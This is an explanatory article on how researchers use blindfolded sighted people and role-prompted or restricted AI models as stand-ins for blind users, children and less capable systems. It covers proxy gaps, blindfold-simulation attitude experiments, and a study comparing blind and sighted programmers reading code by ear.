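# Blindfolded people and restricted AI models as stand-ins for people and systems with real limits

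## Why researchers use stand-ins, and what a stand-in can get wrong

A stand-in, or proxy, is a person or system that researchers study in place of the one they want to learn about, which is called the target. Disability researchers have long used stand-ins, for example by having blindfolded sighted people try out a device meant for blind people. Stand-ins are now common in artificial intelligence research too, where a capable program stands in for a less capable person or program. Researchers in both fields need to know when a stand-in's results also hold for the target.

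*Insight* (2026) tested a phone tool for blind and visually impaired users on eleven members of a university class. None of them was blind or visually impaired, so they looked away from the phone while using the tool. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told six AI models to take a reading test the way a typical Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old would. The models got between 95.6 and 98.5 percent of the answers right, while real pupils in grades 4 to 6 got 68.7 percent.

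### Why not study the target directly

Researchers who study how people use computers broadly agree that they should test with representative users, as Sears and Hanson note in *Representing users in accessibility research*. This is hard with blind users because blindness is rare. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), a study with twelve blind or low-vision participants, gives this as the reason such studies usually have six to twelve participants. Students are easy to find, and a blindfold costs almost nothing. According to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of AI tools for making websites usable by disabled people, many studies rely on their own authors, students or developers. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) checked 85 papers for visually impaired participants and found that only 16 had any. Five papers had run a human study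 with nobody from the sight-loss community.

The word "proxy" has a second use in this literature. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of papers from 1994 to 2019, applies it mostly to caregivers and specialists who give a disabled person's point of view on their behalf, sometimes to spare them effort or to get around a difficulty in communicating. These proxies report on the disabled person, whereas a blindfolded volunteer does the task in a blind person's place.

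With AI the obstacle is more often money or time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody builds one just to see how it would behave without some piece of knowledge. Smaller systems are cheaper but still take a lot of work. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) wanted a model with no knowledge of the world after that year. They gathered historical text amounting to 54 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' credits. The examples ordinarily used to teach a model to answer questions would have brought back modern knowledge, so they built the answers from the words of pre-1913 documents. Later knowledge can get in despite such care. They mention an earlier model, with a supposed limit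 of 1930, that correctly named the American president of 1936. Researchers can avoid this work by telling a modern system, in one sentence, to pretend that the year is 1913.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Take Out Your Calculators* that trying out new exam questions on real pupils takes several weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so they tried simulated pupils.

Researchers also use stand-ins when the target does not exist yet. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, AI systems that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. They hope such agents will one day test software for accessibility and work alongside blind users, and they limited existing agents to see how far off that is. In other cases, the target exists but its results lie in the future. Researchers cannot score a forecast about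 next year until next year, so some ask models to forecast past events while ignoring what they know of the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this practice in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

### Limiting a person, limiting a model

A blindness simulation is an exercise or test in which a sighted person temporarily works without sight, usually under a blindfold. It leaves out the skills blind people develop with practice, and this is easiest to see in computer use. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that speaks the text and controls on a screen or sends them to a braille display. They operate it mostly from the keyboard. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks. The sighted group mainly used the mouse, while the other group mainly used the keyboard. Some people in the keyboard group stepped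 through a page item by item, and others used shortcuts to jump around it. A sighted person who has just put on a blindfold has had no chance to learn those shortcuts.

Blind people also differ in when they became blind. Some are born blind, and others lose their sight later. Silverman argues in *The Perils of Playing Blind* that briefly wearing a blindfold resembles the first moments of becoming blind and has little in common with life after years of adjustment. People born blind never went through those first moments. So "blind people" is too broad a description of the group a blindfolded volunteer stands in for. The same volunteer might be a fairly good stand-in for someone who lost their sight last week but a very poor one for someone who has used a screen reader for twenty years.

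Most of the AI stand-ins are large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to perform language tasks. Training uses examples to repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The training data contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. A prompt is the input a user gives the trained model, and it doesn't change the weights.

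The easiest way to limit a language model is to ask it to act limited. A role prompt, for example, instructs the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a fifth-grader. When a capable model is told to know or do less, the limitation is feigned, because the model still has whatever it learned in training.

Researchers can also take away a model's inputs, tools or actions without changing the model itself. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did this to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. The agent completed 78.3 percent of 60 tasks with its normal controls, 41.7 percent when limited to the keyboard, and 28.3 percent when its view of the screen was magnified to 150 percent.

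The remaining option is to alter the model, for instance by training it further until it no longer answers questions on some subject. The altered model is still a stand-in if researchers want to know about a model that never learned the subject. The 1913 model of Luo and colleagues is much closer to such a model, because its makers kept out as much post-1913 knowledge as they could from the start.

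### The proxy gap

The simplest check on a stand-in is to give it and the target the same test and subtract:

G = M(stand-in) − M(target)

The proxy gap, G, is the stand-in's score minus the target's on a measure M that applies to both, such as the share of tasks completed. A gap of zero means the two scores match. If blind shoppers using screen readers complete 70 percent of purchases on a website and blindfolded students complete 45 percent, G is −25 percentage points, and a shop that relied on the students would think its site much worse for blind customers than it is. When lower scores are better, as with time or number of errors, a negative gap means the stand-in did better than the target.

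In the reading test, the highest-scoring model, playing a fifth-grader, scored 0.985, while the real pupils averaged 0.687, a gap of +0.298. Balog and Bakken calculated that random guessing would score 0.378, a gap of −0.309. The model was therefore about as far above the real average as random guessing was below it. To estimate how small a gap can reasonably get, they also divided the real pupils into two halves, keeping each school class together, and found that the halves' average scores differed by 0.026. A stand-in with a gap of that size would match the pupils about as closely as one half of them matched the other.

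Researchers use stand-ins because M(target) is hard to get, but they need M(target) to calculate the gap, G. *VIP-Sim* (2025), which presents software that imitates visual impairments for designers, reports that almost no studies had checked their simulated impairments with people who have the real ones.

### Score, ranking and method

A stand-in may be useful even when its score is wrong. Someone choosing between designs needs only their ranking, from best to worst. Someone repairing a design needs to know the method, meaning how the target does the task and where it goes wrong. In this example, the invented website has three designs of its checkout page and two groups of blindfolded testers. The figures are percentages of purchases completed.

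| Checkout design | Blind shoppers | Testers, group X | Testers, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 45 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 80 |
| Average | 70 | 45 | 70 |

Group X's results are all 25 points too low, but they put the designs in the right order, so the shop would correctly choose A. Group Y's results have an average gap of zero, but they would lead the shop to choose the worst of the three designs.

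The reading study produced something like group Y. To check their own approach, Balog and Bakken took the models' nearly perfect answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have accepted this stand-in. But the correlation between which questions were hard for the altered models and which were hard for the pupils was close to zero, because random errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. Between two halves of the real pupils, the correlation was about 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

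Acquaye and colleagues found that simulated pupils could predict roughly which questions were hard, but often favoured different wrong answers from real pupils. They had language models play whole classrooms of pupils, from weak to advanced, answering 631 multiple-choice questions from the American national mathematics assessment. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. These were the best figures, from a combination of three models picked because they had done well, and some single models reached only about 0.4. The most popular wrong answer was the same for simulated and real pupils on 31 to 47 percent of questions, depending on the model, compared with 20 to 25 percent expected by chance. An exam board could therefore use these simulated classrooms for a first sorting of questions into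 easy and hard, but a teacher would learn little from them about what children misunderstand about fractions.

### Missing adaptation and leftover ability

A stand-in can misrepresent its target in two main ways. It may lack skills and habits that the target has built around its limit, such as the shortcuts of an experienced screen-reader user. This missing adaptation usually makes the stand-in do worse than the target. The stand-in may also use knowledge or skills that the target would not have, and this leftover ability usually makes it do better.

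Role prompts are prone to leftover ability. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) prints some of the working of a small model that was given the role of a kindergarten student and a fourth-degree polynomial to solve. The model writes, as no kindergartener could, that such problems are not usually part of a kindergarten curriculum and that a real kindergartener might say "I don't know".

Restricting a stand-in from outside tends to reveal that it lacks the adaptations that come with a real limit. The keyboard-only agent's drop from 78.3 to 41.7 percent does not measure how it differs from blind and low-vision users, because it compares the agent only with itself. The evidence about those users comes from recordings of how people and agents worked. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues concluded from the recordings that the restricted agents did not reproduce the finer points of how people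 use assistive technology. Also, a keyboard-only rule by itself removes the mouse but leaves the screen in view, which is a large remaining ability for an agent meant to resemble a screen-reader user.

A single stand-in can easily have both faults. A blindfolded shopper does not know the screen reader's commands but has seen hundreds of checkout pages and has a fair idea of where the "pay" button should be. If that memory adds 15 points to the score and clumsiness with the keyboard subtracts 15, G is zero only because the two effects cancel. On unfamiliar office software, the memory would help little, the clumsiness would still subtract 15 points, and a gap would appear. The possibility of such cancellation is the main reason to distrust a good match on one test.

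The direction of each error is only a tendency. A habit that helps a blind user on most pages can waste time on an unusual one, and a blindfolded sighted person can be wrong about how a page looks. A model told to play a beginner could also overdo the part and miss questions that real beginners get right.

### Beliefs about blind people and performance beside them

Experiments with blindfolds and similar limits have produced two kinds of finding that are easy to confuse. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, measured how a short simulation affects sighted students' opinions of blind people's abilities. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah (2025), in *ToPSen*, compared the performance of sighted and blind programmers working by sound alone.

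Only the comparison of programmers yields a proxy gap. An experiment on beliefs measures sighted people's opinions of blind people and doesn't test blind people themselves. If those opinions drop after the exercise, the exercise had an effect, but whether the new opinions are too low depends on what blind people can do. Similarly, the size of a proxy gap doesn't show how the exercise changes beliefs. Blindfolded programmers might match blind colleagues on every measure and still conclude that blind people must find programming miserable, or they might do far worse and come away impressed by what blind programmers can do.

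Designers often put on a blindfold to judge a product and treat the resulting impression as data. After ten frustrating minutes, a designer may conclude that blind customers cannot manage the checkout page. That is a claim about performance, and testing it requires watching blind customers use the page.

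## What a short blindfold exercise does to sighted people's judgments

Silverman and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of Colorado Boulder to test whether briefly wearing a blindfold changes what sighted students think blind people can do. They randomly assigned students to wear a blindfold or join a comparison group.

The blindfolded students spent about 30 minutes sorting coins by value, walking across a room and down a hallway with a zigzag, and pouring water from a pitcher. The pitcher's spout was closed, and the students had to discover this and open it before filling a glass as full as they could without spilling (Lock, 2015, *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help*). They had canes for the hallway, but nobody taught them how to use one (Silverman, 2017, *The Impact of Disability Simulations*). Silverman, who has been blind since birth, stayed away from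 the sessions to avoid influencing the students' answers. Jason Gwinn, a sighted co-author, ran the sessions or trained the assistants who did.

In the first experiment, some comparison students did the tasks with full sight and others imitated a different impairment, such as an amputation. In the second, some again did the tasks with full sight, while others watched someone else do them blindfolded. The students who imitated a different impairment and those who watched both ended up with a higher opinion of blind people's abilities than the blindfolded students did. This suggests that the blindfolded students' lower opinion didn't come simply from spending a frustrating half hour with a pretend disability or from seeing how hard the tasks are without sight.

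All the students then compared the average blind person with the average sighted person at eight activities, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equal) to 7 (much better). The activities included teaching in an elementary school and living in one's own house or apartment. The questionnaire also had decoy items, such as recognising voices and finding one's way in the dark. Silverman hoped that if students could give blind people high marks on those, they would be more honest about the rest.

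In both experiments, the blindfolded students gave lower ratings than the comparison students. Silverman reports differences of d = 0.55 in the first experiment (p = .007) and d = 0.38 in the second (p = .021). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen blindfolded student would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen comparison student about 65 percent of the time. For a d of 0.38, the figure is about 61 percent, and with no effect it would be 50 percent.

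Across the two experiments, 52 percent of the students who had worn a blindfold thought that a typical blind person would manage a home of their own less well than a typical sighted person, compared with 32 percent of the other students. The exercise therefore changed the answer of roughly one student in five, though almost half of the blindfolded students still saw no disadvantage.

The blindfolded students were also more pessimistic about how they themselves would fare if they went blind. In the second experiment, students imagined that they had just gone blind and graphed how limiting it would be at six-month intervals over the next three years. Nearly everyone started at 9 or 10 out of 10. Both groups expected life to get easier, but the blindfolded students expected slower improvement and predicted significantly more limitation at the end of the third year.

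### Why half an hour affects beliefs about a lifetime

Silverman and colleagues think the exercise lets people briefly experience something like the first moments of blindness, and that people then use that experience to judge those who have been blind for years. The idea builds on the dual judgment model, which Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues describe in *Changing Places* (2013). In this model, people guess how someone else reacts to a situation by first predicting how they would react themselves, then adjusting for the ways the other person seems different.

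In one of their studies, students read about three hikers who lost their food in the Alaskan wilderness, and 79 percent said they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. People do this even when the situation could never happen to them. Another 139 students read about either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth, then rated how much they had mentally traded places, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Men who read about the birth averaged 0.98, and women who read about the cancer averaged 1.27.

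A student who has just bumped along a hallway blindfolded has a vivid, unpleasant experience to draw on for the first step. The second step requires allowing for years of practice, and a sighted student may have little idea what that practice achieves. The blindfolded students' other answers fit this account. They thought blind people feel more fear, anger, confusion and distress from day to day than the comparison students did. They had just had much the same feelings themselves, and one said, "Thank God I'm not blind!" after taking off the blindfold.

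The theory also helps explain why other simulations make people kinder. Silverman describes a study in which people watched a man wolfing down cheeseburgers and judged him less harshly when they were hungry too. A hungry viewer is in much the same state as a hungry eater, so the viewer's feelings are a decent guide to the eater's. But a student who has worn a blindfold for half an hour is in a very different state from someone who has been blind for thirty years.

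Even without a blindfold, people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, which psychologists call impact bias. People asked to imagine life five years after winning the lottery expect to be happier than real winners say they are. Similarly, people who imagine losing the ability to walk expect a worse life than people who cannot walk describe. Silverman, drawing on work by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005), explains that people with a new disability learn other ways of doing things, find support, and turn their attention to parts of life that the disability does not affect. Someone imagining the disability tends to focus on its beginning. The blindfold seems to strengthen this tendency, since the students who wore one predicted a slower recovery.

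The evidence that projection causes the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Students' forecasts for themselves and their ratings of blind people both became more pessimistic after the blindfold, as they would if projection were the cause. But a bad mood could produce the same pattern if it made students gloomy about everything to do with blindness. Researchers could separate the two explanations by frightening some students for half an hour in a way unrelated to sight, then asking them the same questions about blind people.

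### Lower ratings and wrong ratings

Nobody measured how well blind people do the eight activities, so the blindfolded students' lower ratings could be more or less accurate than the comparison students' ratings. Suppose the students had guessed how many of 100 experienced blind cane users could walk the zigzag hallway without touching a wall, and the comparison students said 70 while the blindfolded students said 50. The blindfold would have worsened an underestimate if the true number were 95, but corrected an overestimate if it were 50.

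The ratings may already have been too low. *Attitudes of employers towards people with visual impairment* (2024), a review, describes a 2019 study by McDonnall and colleagues of 450 American employers and 322 sighted professionals who work with blind people. The study used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link two ideas, here blindness and incompetence. Employers averaged 0.76, a strong association, and the professionals averaged 0.30, a slight one. If contact with blind people gives the professionals a more accurate picture, ordinary sighted people start out too pessimistic. But the test measures sighted people's associations and, like the blindfold experiments, doesn't measure what blind people can do.

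Silverman has better evidence about how blind people feel. In an unpublished survey of 500 blind adults, she and Cohen found that the average score was well above the midpoint of an established life satisfaction scale. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that blind people spend their days in fear and confusion. But it is little evidence of whether they can work as chefs, since a person can be satisfied with life while needing a lot of help.

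To show that students misjudge blind people's abilities, researchers would need to ask students to predict how well blind people will do a specific task, then have blind people do it. They would also need to specify which blind people they mean, since a low rating might be accurate for someone newly blind and badly wrong for someone blind from birth. Employment figures would be a poor substitute because employers who doubt blind people's abilities hire fewer of them, so the figures would partly reflect the belief being tested.

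A lower estimate of someone's ability can do harm even before anyone knows how accurate it is. Silverman retells a case from Wright (1978) in which a preschool aide tried out a wheelchair to understand a pupil with cerebral palsy. Afterwards the aide began pushing the child around, although the child had already managed without help. Compared with what the child had shown he or she could do, the aide's new judgment was worse than the old one.

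### Other simulated disabilities

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the blindfold experiments since 2015. The closest later study, *Crip For A Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017), simulated other impairments and measured mostly feelings and attitudes. In its first experiment, 60 students were randomly assigned to one of three stations. According to *Disability Simulations* (Silverman, 2017), one group read lips while wearing earplugs, another fetched lunch in a wheelchair, and the third read backwards text as a rough imitation of dyslexia. In the second experiment, all 50 students read driving directions through low-vision goggles, read them backwards, and listened to them with earplugs in.

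Students in both experiments felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterwards than before. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with them did not improve. In the second experiment they expressed more pity and more discomfort about such interactions, and they were no more willing to interview disabled students for a project on campus accessibility. Students who met disabled people less than once a month felt the most frustration, guilt, anxiety and depression.

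The experiments by Nario-Redmond and colleagues are weaker evidence of cause than the blindfold experiments. They compared students' answers before and after the exercise, and the first experiment used random assignment only to decide which impairment each student would imitate. No group skipped the exercise, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice. The competence ratings that fell were students' ratings of themselves, so the study supports the finding about distress more than the finding about blind people's abilities.

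Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found more mixed results. Flower, Burns and Bottsford-Miller (2007), in *Meta-analysis of disability simulation research*, found almost no overall effect on attitudes (d = 0.04, toward improvement). Ma and Mak (2022), in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, pooled 12 articles with about 1,076 participants. Most of the simulations used wheelchairs, and Ma and Mak excluded simulations of blindness. In the table below, a minus sign means a worse view of disabled people or, in the last row, more negative emotions.

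| Work | Simulated disability | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues, experiment 1 | Blindness | Judged abilities | −0.55 |
| Silverman and colleagues, experiment 2 | Blindness | Judged abilities | −0.38 |
| Flower and colleagues | Various | Attitudes | +0.04 |
| Ma and Mak | Mobility | Stereotypes, straight afterwards | −0.01 |
| Ma and Mak, an hour or less | Mobility | Stereotypes, straight afterwards | −0.65 |
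| Ma and Mak | Mobility | Stereotypes, at a later follow-up | +0.57 |
| Ma and Mak | Mobility | Emotions, straight afterwards | −1.51 |

The figure for exercises of an hour or less comes from only two studies, and the difference between short and long exercises could easily be chance (p = .09). It is at most weak support for Silverman and colleagues, whose blindfold exercise was also short. Flower and colleagues found the reverse, with the best results from exercises under 30 minutes (d = 0.54), followed by those of an hour or more (0.35), and almost no effect in between (0.03). Those numbers can average 0.04 only if nearly all the weight falls on the middle group, which would mean the other two groups contain very little data. It is hard to draw any conclusion about length from these results.

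Stereotypes had not changed immediately after the wheelchair exercises but had weakened by the follow-up. This result also rests on few people, about 107 in three samples. It is still a reason for caution about the blindfold experiments, because Silverman and colleagues gave out their questionnaires right after the tasks. A week later, some students may have changed their minds as the fright wore off, or the memory may have stayed with them.

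The pooled studies also differ in quality. Only four of the 12 articles that Ma and Mak used were randomised controlled trials, and five had no comparison group. An average near zero can also result from people changing in opposite directions. I don't think the average contradicts the blindfold findings, because a wheelchair exercise may teach people about stairs and kerbs, while a blindfolded student mostly learns that pouring water is difficult.

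### The case for simulation

Teachers who use simulations usually want to produce empathy and a wish to help, and an old experiment suggests that simulations can do this. Clore and Jeffery (1972) randomly assigned college students to cross their campus for 25 minutes on foot or in a wheelchair. The wheelchair group reported more empathy with people with physical impairments and more interest in giving money to accessibility groups. Four months later, they were still more likely to volunteer to help a disabled person when asked.

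Later evidence on helping is less encouraging. Students in the study by Nario-Redmond and colleagues felt warmer but did not offer more help. Ma and Mak found a small average increase in willingness to act for inclusion (d = 0.12), but the true effect could well be zero. Recent defences of simulation in medical training often rely on participants' opinions of it. In *A Taste of Our Own Medicine* (Portieles Peña and Weber, 2025), 58 medical students and doctors in training walked on crutches, wore neck collars and tasted thickened water. Afterwards, 98 percent said the exercise helped them empathise with patients, but people can sincerely report this and still be wrong about what patients can do.

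People can feel empathy for someone and still have a low opinion of that person's abilities. A student who comes away from the exercise thinking that blindness is terrible may give generously to a charity for blind people and then hesitate to hire a blind applicant. Silverman argues that many of the problems disabled people face come more from pity and overprotection than from callousness. If so, increased sympathy is a poor measure of whether the exercise worked.

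Writing on VisionAware, a website about sight loss, a vision-rehabilitation professional responded to the 2015 findings by defending well-guided exercises. The writer had bumbled through Dialogue in the Dark, an exhibition in which blind guides lead visitors through darkened rooms, and concluded only that sighted people rely too much on their eyes. But the writer's blind friend Daniel Aronoff had a neighbour who came back from the same exhibition and told him how brave he must be "to live like that".

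### Teaching skills and meeting blind people

Silverman would keep the blindfold only if the exercise also teaches people how to do things without sight and lets them meet blind people as equals. An instructor might teach a student to tell a few braille letters apart or to follow a simple route with a cane. Some trainee mobility instructors spend hundreds of hours under a blindfold, often learning beside blind students. If people do project their own experience under a blindfold onto blind people, improving that experience should improve their opinion of blind people.

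In a 2017 study by Silverman and five colleagues, students of occupational and physical therapy learned to move from a chair to a wheelchair and cross a room in it, then made a sandwich with their weaker hand and some helpful gadgets. Afterwards, they gave higher estimates of how happy and healthy people with these disabilities consider themselves. The exercise did not involve blindness, and the study only compared the students' estimates before and after it. The students rated happiness and health, so the result does not show whether their view of disabled people's abilities changed.

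The evidence is mixed on whether contact with disabled people makes these exercises more effective. Krahé and Altwasser (2006) had students play goalball, a sport designed for blind people, alongside blind players, with everyone blindfolded. Goalball and similar activities, such as wheelchair racing, together improved attitudes more than a lecture did, but the design cannot separate the effect of the contact from that of the sport. Ma and Mak found no sign that wheelchair exercises worked better when disabled people helped to run them. Participants in *"Sympathy" vs. "Empathy"* (2022) who had tried both ordinary simulations and building audits led by disabled people tended to call the simulations embarrassing and the audits empowering.

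Even a successful version of Silverman's exercise would need a check on whether students' judgments are accurate. The researchers deliberately made the 2017 tasks easy enough for beginners, and easy tasks could make people too optimistic, just as frightening ones could make them too pessimistic. Silverman suggests counting an exercise as effective if it moves attitudes away from the public's usual biases. That works as long as the public is in fact too pessimistic and the exercise does not make people too optimistic instead. A teacher could test students' accuracy by having them predict how a blind cane user will manage the hallway, and then inviting one to walk it.

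## Blind and sighted programmers working by sound alone

Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah gave twelve blind and twelve sighted programmers the same short tasks, and everyone had to read the code only by listening to a computer voice. They knew of no earlier study that compared the two groups under such closely matched conditions. The sighted experts understood short programs about as accurately as the blind experts did, but they took longer and worked differently.

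Everyone worked in Python, a common programming language that uses indentation, the blank space at the start of a line, to mark which lines belong together. A line indented four spaces more than the one above it usually belongs to that line, and a program can nest several levels this way. A sighted programmer can see this structure at a glance, but someone listening to the code learns about it only if the spaces are read aloud.

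### A server without a screen

Researchers usually blindfold sighted people who stand in for blind programmers, but Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah did not, because blindfolds can cause distress. They asked the sighted programmers to imagine writing code on a headless server, a remote computer with no graphical display, which replied only in speech. The programmers could not see the code, but they could still see their surroundings.

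The method's full name is Task-Oriented Priming and Sensory Alignment. "Priming" refers to the story about the server, which presents listening as a technical requirement of the job. "Alignment" means that both groups get the same spoken output. The idea came from temporary difficulties that anyone can have with a computer, such as glare or recovery from eye surgery. Someone with a shopping bag in each hand has to find another way to use a phone, but isn't pretending to be disabled. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah kept every program under 30 lines so that sighted people could take part without long training in assistive technology.

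The story is a little contrived, since programmers normally reach a headless server from a computer that has a screen. A bigger weakness is that the study had no blindfolded group, so it can't show that the server story spared people distress or changed how well they worked. The story didn't remove all frustration. One sighted novice, after listening to a list of numbers several times, burst out, "How can I remember all of these values!" To test the story's effect, researchers would have to assign some sighted programmers to a blindfold and others to the server story, then compare their moods and scores.

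### Tasks and results

Each group had eight experts and four novices. Participants rated their own skill, and the researchers checked the ratings during the session. Everyone first learned the editor's controls. The up and down arrows made the voice read a whole line, and the left and right arrows made it read a single character. Other shortcuts ran the program or jumped to a line number.

In the reading task, participants predicted what a program would print and described where one of its statements sat in the program's structure. The accuracy score covers only the structure description, which earned full points if it gave the statement's indentation level and named every statement it sat inside. In the second task, participants found and fixed a syntax error, a breach of Python's grammar that stops a program from running. In the third, they turned an outline into working code, and the researchers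 counted their mistakes along the way. Participants did two or three versions of each task at their normal pace, putting accuracy first.

The table gives each group's average, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Measure | Blind experts | Sighted experts | Blind novices | Sighted novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, seconds | 140.6 (23.8) | 181.4 (50.2) | 190.9 (82.6) | 225.2 (60.8) |
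| Reading, accuracy in percent | 79.7 (10.9) | 77.4 (11.2) | 46.3 (20.2) | 41.7 (5.5) |
| Error correction, seconds | 71.7 (38.8) | 96.5 (54.5) | 106.5 (52.0) | 237.3 (64.3) |
| Writing, seconds | 81.3 (45.7) | 131.5 (48.9) | 181.5 (51.5) | 254.8 (84.7) |
| Writing, errors per block of code | 0.40 (0.89) | 1.50 (1.70) | 2.75 (1.71) | 5.33 (1.53) |

The blind experts had the best average on every measure. Compared with them, the sighted experts took 29 percent longer to read a program, 35 percent longer to correct an error and 62 percent longer to write code, but were only about 2 percentage points less accurate. The sighted experts did better than the blind novices on all five measures, so programming skill mattered more than experience of working without sight.

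### One short program, two ways of working

This faulty program is one of several by participants that Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah reproduce:

```
data = [-7, 9, 2, -5, 4]
value = 0
for i in data:
    if i < 0:
        value = value + i
print("value is, value)
```

The first line stores a list of five numbers, and the second sets a running total to zero. The third line starts a loop that takes the numbers one at a time. The fourth checks whether the number is below zero, and if so, the fifth adds it to the total. The last line should print the total, −12, but it lacks a quotation mark after "is", so the program doesn't run.

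With the missing mark added, the last line runs once, after the loop has finished, because it starts at the margin. If it began with four spaces, it would belong to the loop, and the program would print five totals: −7, −7, −7, −12 and −12. With eight spaces, it would belong to the condition, and the program would print −7 and −12. The voice in the study skipped the spaces when it read a whole line, so all three versions would have sounded the same.

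A blind expert would typically begin by pressing the down arrow from the first line to the last. This reveals six lines containing a list, a total, a loop with a condition inside it, and a print statement. The expert then checks the doubtful lines character by character. On line five the voice says "space" eight times. On line six it says "p" straight away, so the print statement is outside the loop. One blind expert who described this routine said that a first pass makes most things clear except whether one statement is nested within another. Participants also had to find where the spaces began and ended before counting them, which took extra effort. The expert needs the numbers in the list only after checking the indentation. Half of the blind experts had grasped a program's logic by the end of the first pass and went directly to the values they needed.

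A sighted expert would more likely stop at line one and try to memorise the list. One, given a similar list, grouped the digits as "719 and 54". Memorising mostly didn't help, because participants who did it had to return to the list once they understood the logic. The sighted expert would then pause at the loop and the condition, moving back and forth within them to understand each statement separately.

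The sighted expert soon runs the program to find out what is wrong. The error message gives the file name and line number, the faulty statement, the word "caret", and a description of the error. The caret is a small on-screen pointer under the place where Python detected the problem, but it is puzzling when read aloud as a word. All the sighted participants needed help navigating the error message. Once they had the line number, the experts liked to jump to that line.

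Nine of the twelve blind participants chose to read through the program before fixing the error, while nine of the twelve sighted participants preferred to run it. One sighted expert said nobody needs to read a whole program to fix a syntax error, which is true of the missing quotation mark. Reading first helps when the program has a second fault that Python can't detect, such as a "less than" sign where the programmer meant "greater than". Three of the blind experts also looked for such faults, although the task didn't require it. Two of them found and fixed the syntax error without running the program.

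### Keeping track of the cursor

The two groups of experts also differed when they wrote code. The voice speaks only when the cursor moves, so a programmer can make a mistake and carry on without noticing. A blind novice typed an empty pair of brackets after "print", moved back between them, typed "x" and pressed Enter. This moved the closing bracket to the next line, but the voice didn't announce it. The novice then typed the next piece of code in front of the bracket, and the original mistake became harder and harder to find.

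Blind experts prevented this by checking where the cursor was before pressing Enter. They checked the indentation before starting a new line and often reread the last statement or two, and some went over the whole program before running it. Of the eight sighted experts, four reviewed their logic and indentation, usually after writing the logic. They rarely checked the cursor when they went back to change something, and none of them reread the whole program after editing. One sighted expert avoided mistakes by talking aloud and counting the spaces carefully.

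These checks are a clear case of missing adaptation. But blindness alone doesn't produce them, since the novice who lost the bracket had been blind from birth.

Sighted participants even lost some of their usual formatting habits. One realised afterwards that he normally puts blank lines between groups of statements but had not thought to do so by ear. Others left uneven spacing that they would have noticed immediately on a screen. Blind programmers kept their usual spacing, and some tidied it during their reviews.

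Careful review matters at least as much now that AI systems write so much code. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), 16 screen-reader users spent an average of 61 minutes on a task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They spent 11.7 of those minutes reviewing its answers and code, more than on any other activity, and six asked the assistant to help check them. No sighted group did these tasks by ear, so the study doesn't measure how sighted stand-ins would differ from screen-reader users. Still, a sighted person who rarely reviews code by ear would probably be a poor stand-in for this work.

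### How firm the differences are

Small groups can differ a lot by chance. Welch's t-test compares two averages by dividing the difference between them by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary from one sample to another. It doesn't assume that both groups are equally spread out. For the experts' reading times, with eight people in each group, the calculation is:

t = (181.4 − 140.6) / √(50.2²/8 + 23.8²/8) ≈ 40.8 / 19.6 ≈ 2.1

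The next table gives rough values for all five measures. The last column is the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| Measure, experts only | Sighted minus blind | t | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, seconds | +40.8 | 2.1 | −3 to +85 |
| Reading, accuracy in points | −2.3 | −0.4 | −14 to +10 |
| Error correction, seconds | +24.8 | 1.0 | −26 to +76 |
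| Writing, seconds | +50.2 | 2.1 | −1 to +101 |
| Writing, errors per block | +1.1 | 1.6 | −0.4 to +2.6 |

In groups of this size, t has to reach about 2.1 or 2.2 to meet the usual standard of p < .05. The differences in reading and writing times fall just short of that, and the difference in error correction falls far short. The sighted experts were probably slower at reading and writing, but these data don't show by how much. The true difference in writing time could be close to zero or more than the 81 seconds the blind experts took on average.

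The match in accuracy is just as uncertain. The sighted experts' true accuracy could be 14 points lower than the blind experts' or 10 points higher, so a larger study might find a gap that matters.

Blind participants had better averages than sighted participants of the same skill level on all five measures, among both experts and novices. Ten results in the same direction are more convincing than any single comparison, but they come from the same 24 people and so aren't ten separate pieces of evidence. The difference in method is also fairly convincing. If nine of twelve blind programmers but only three of twelve sighted ones read before running, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such counts, gives p ≈ .04.

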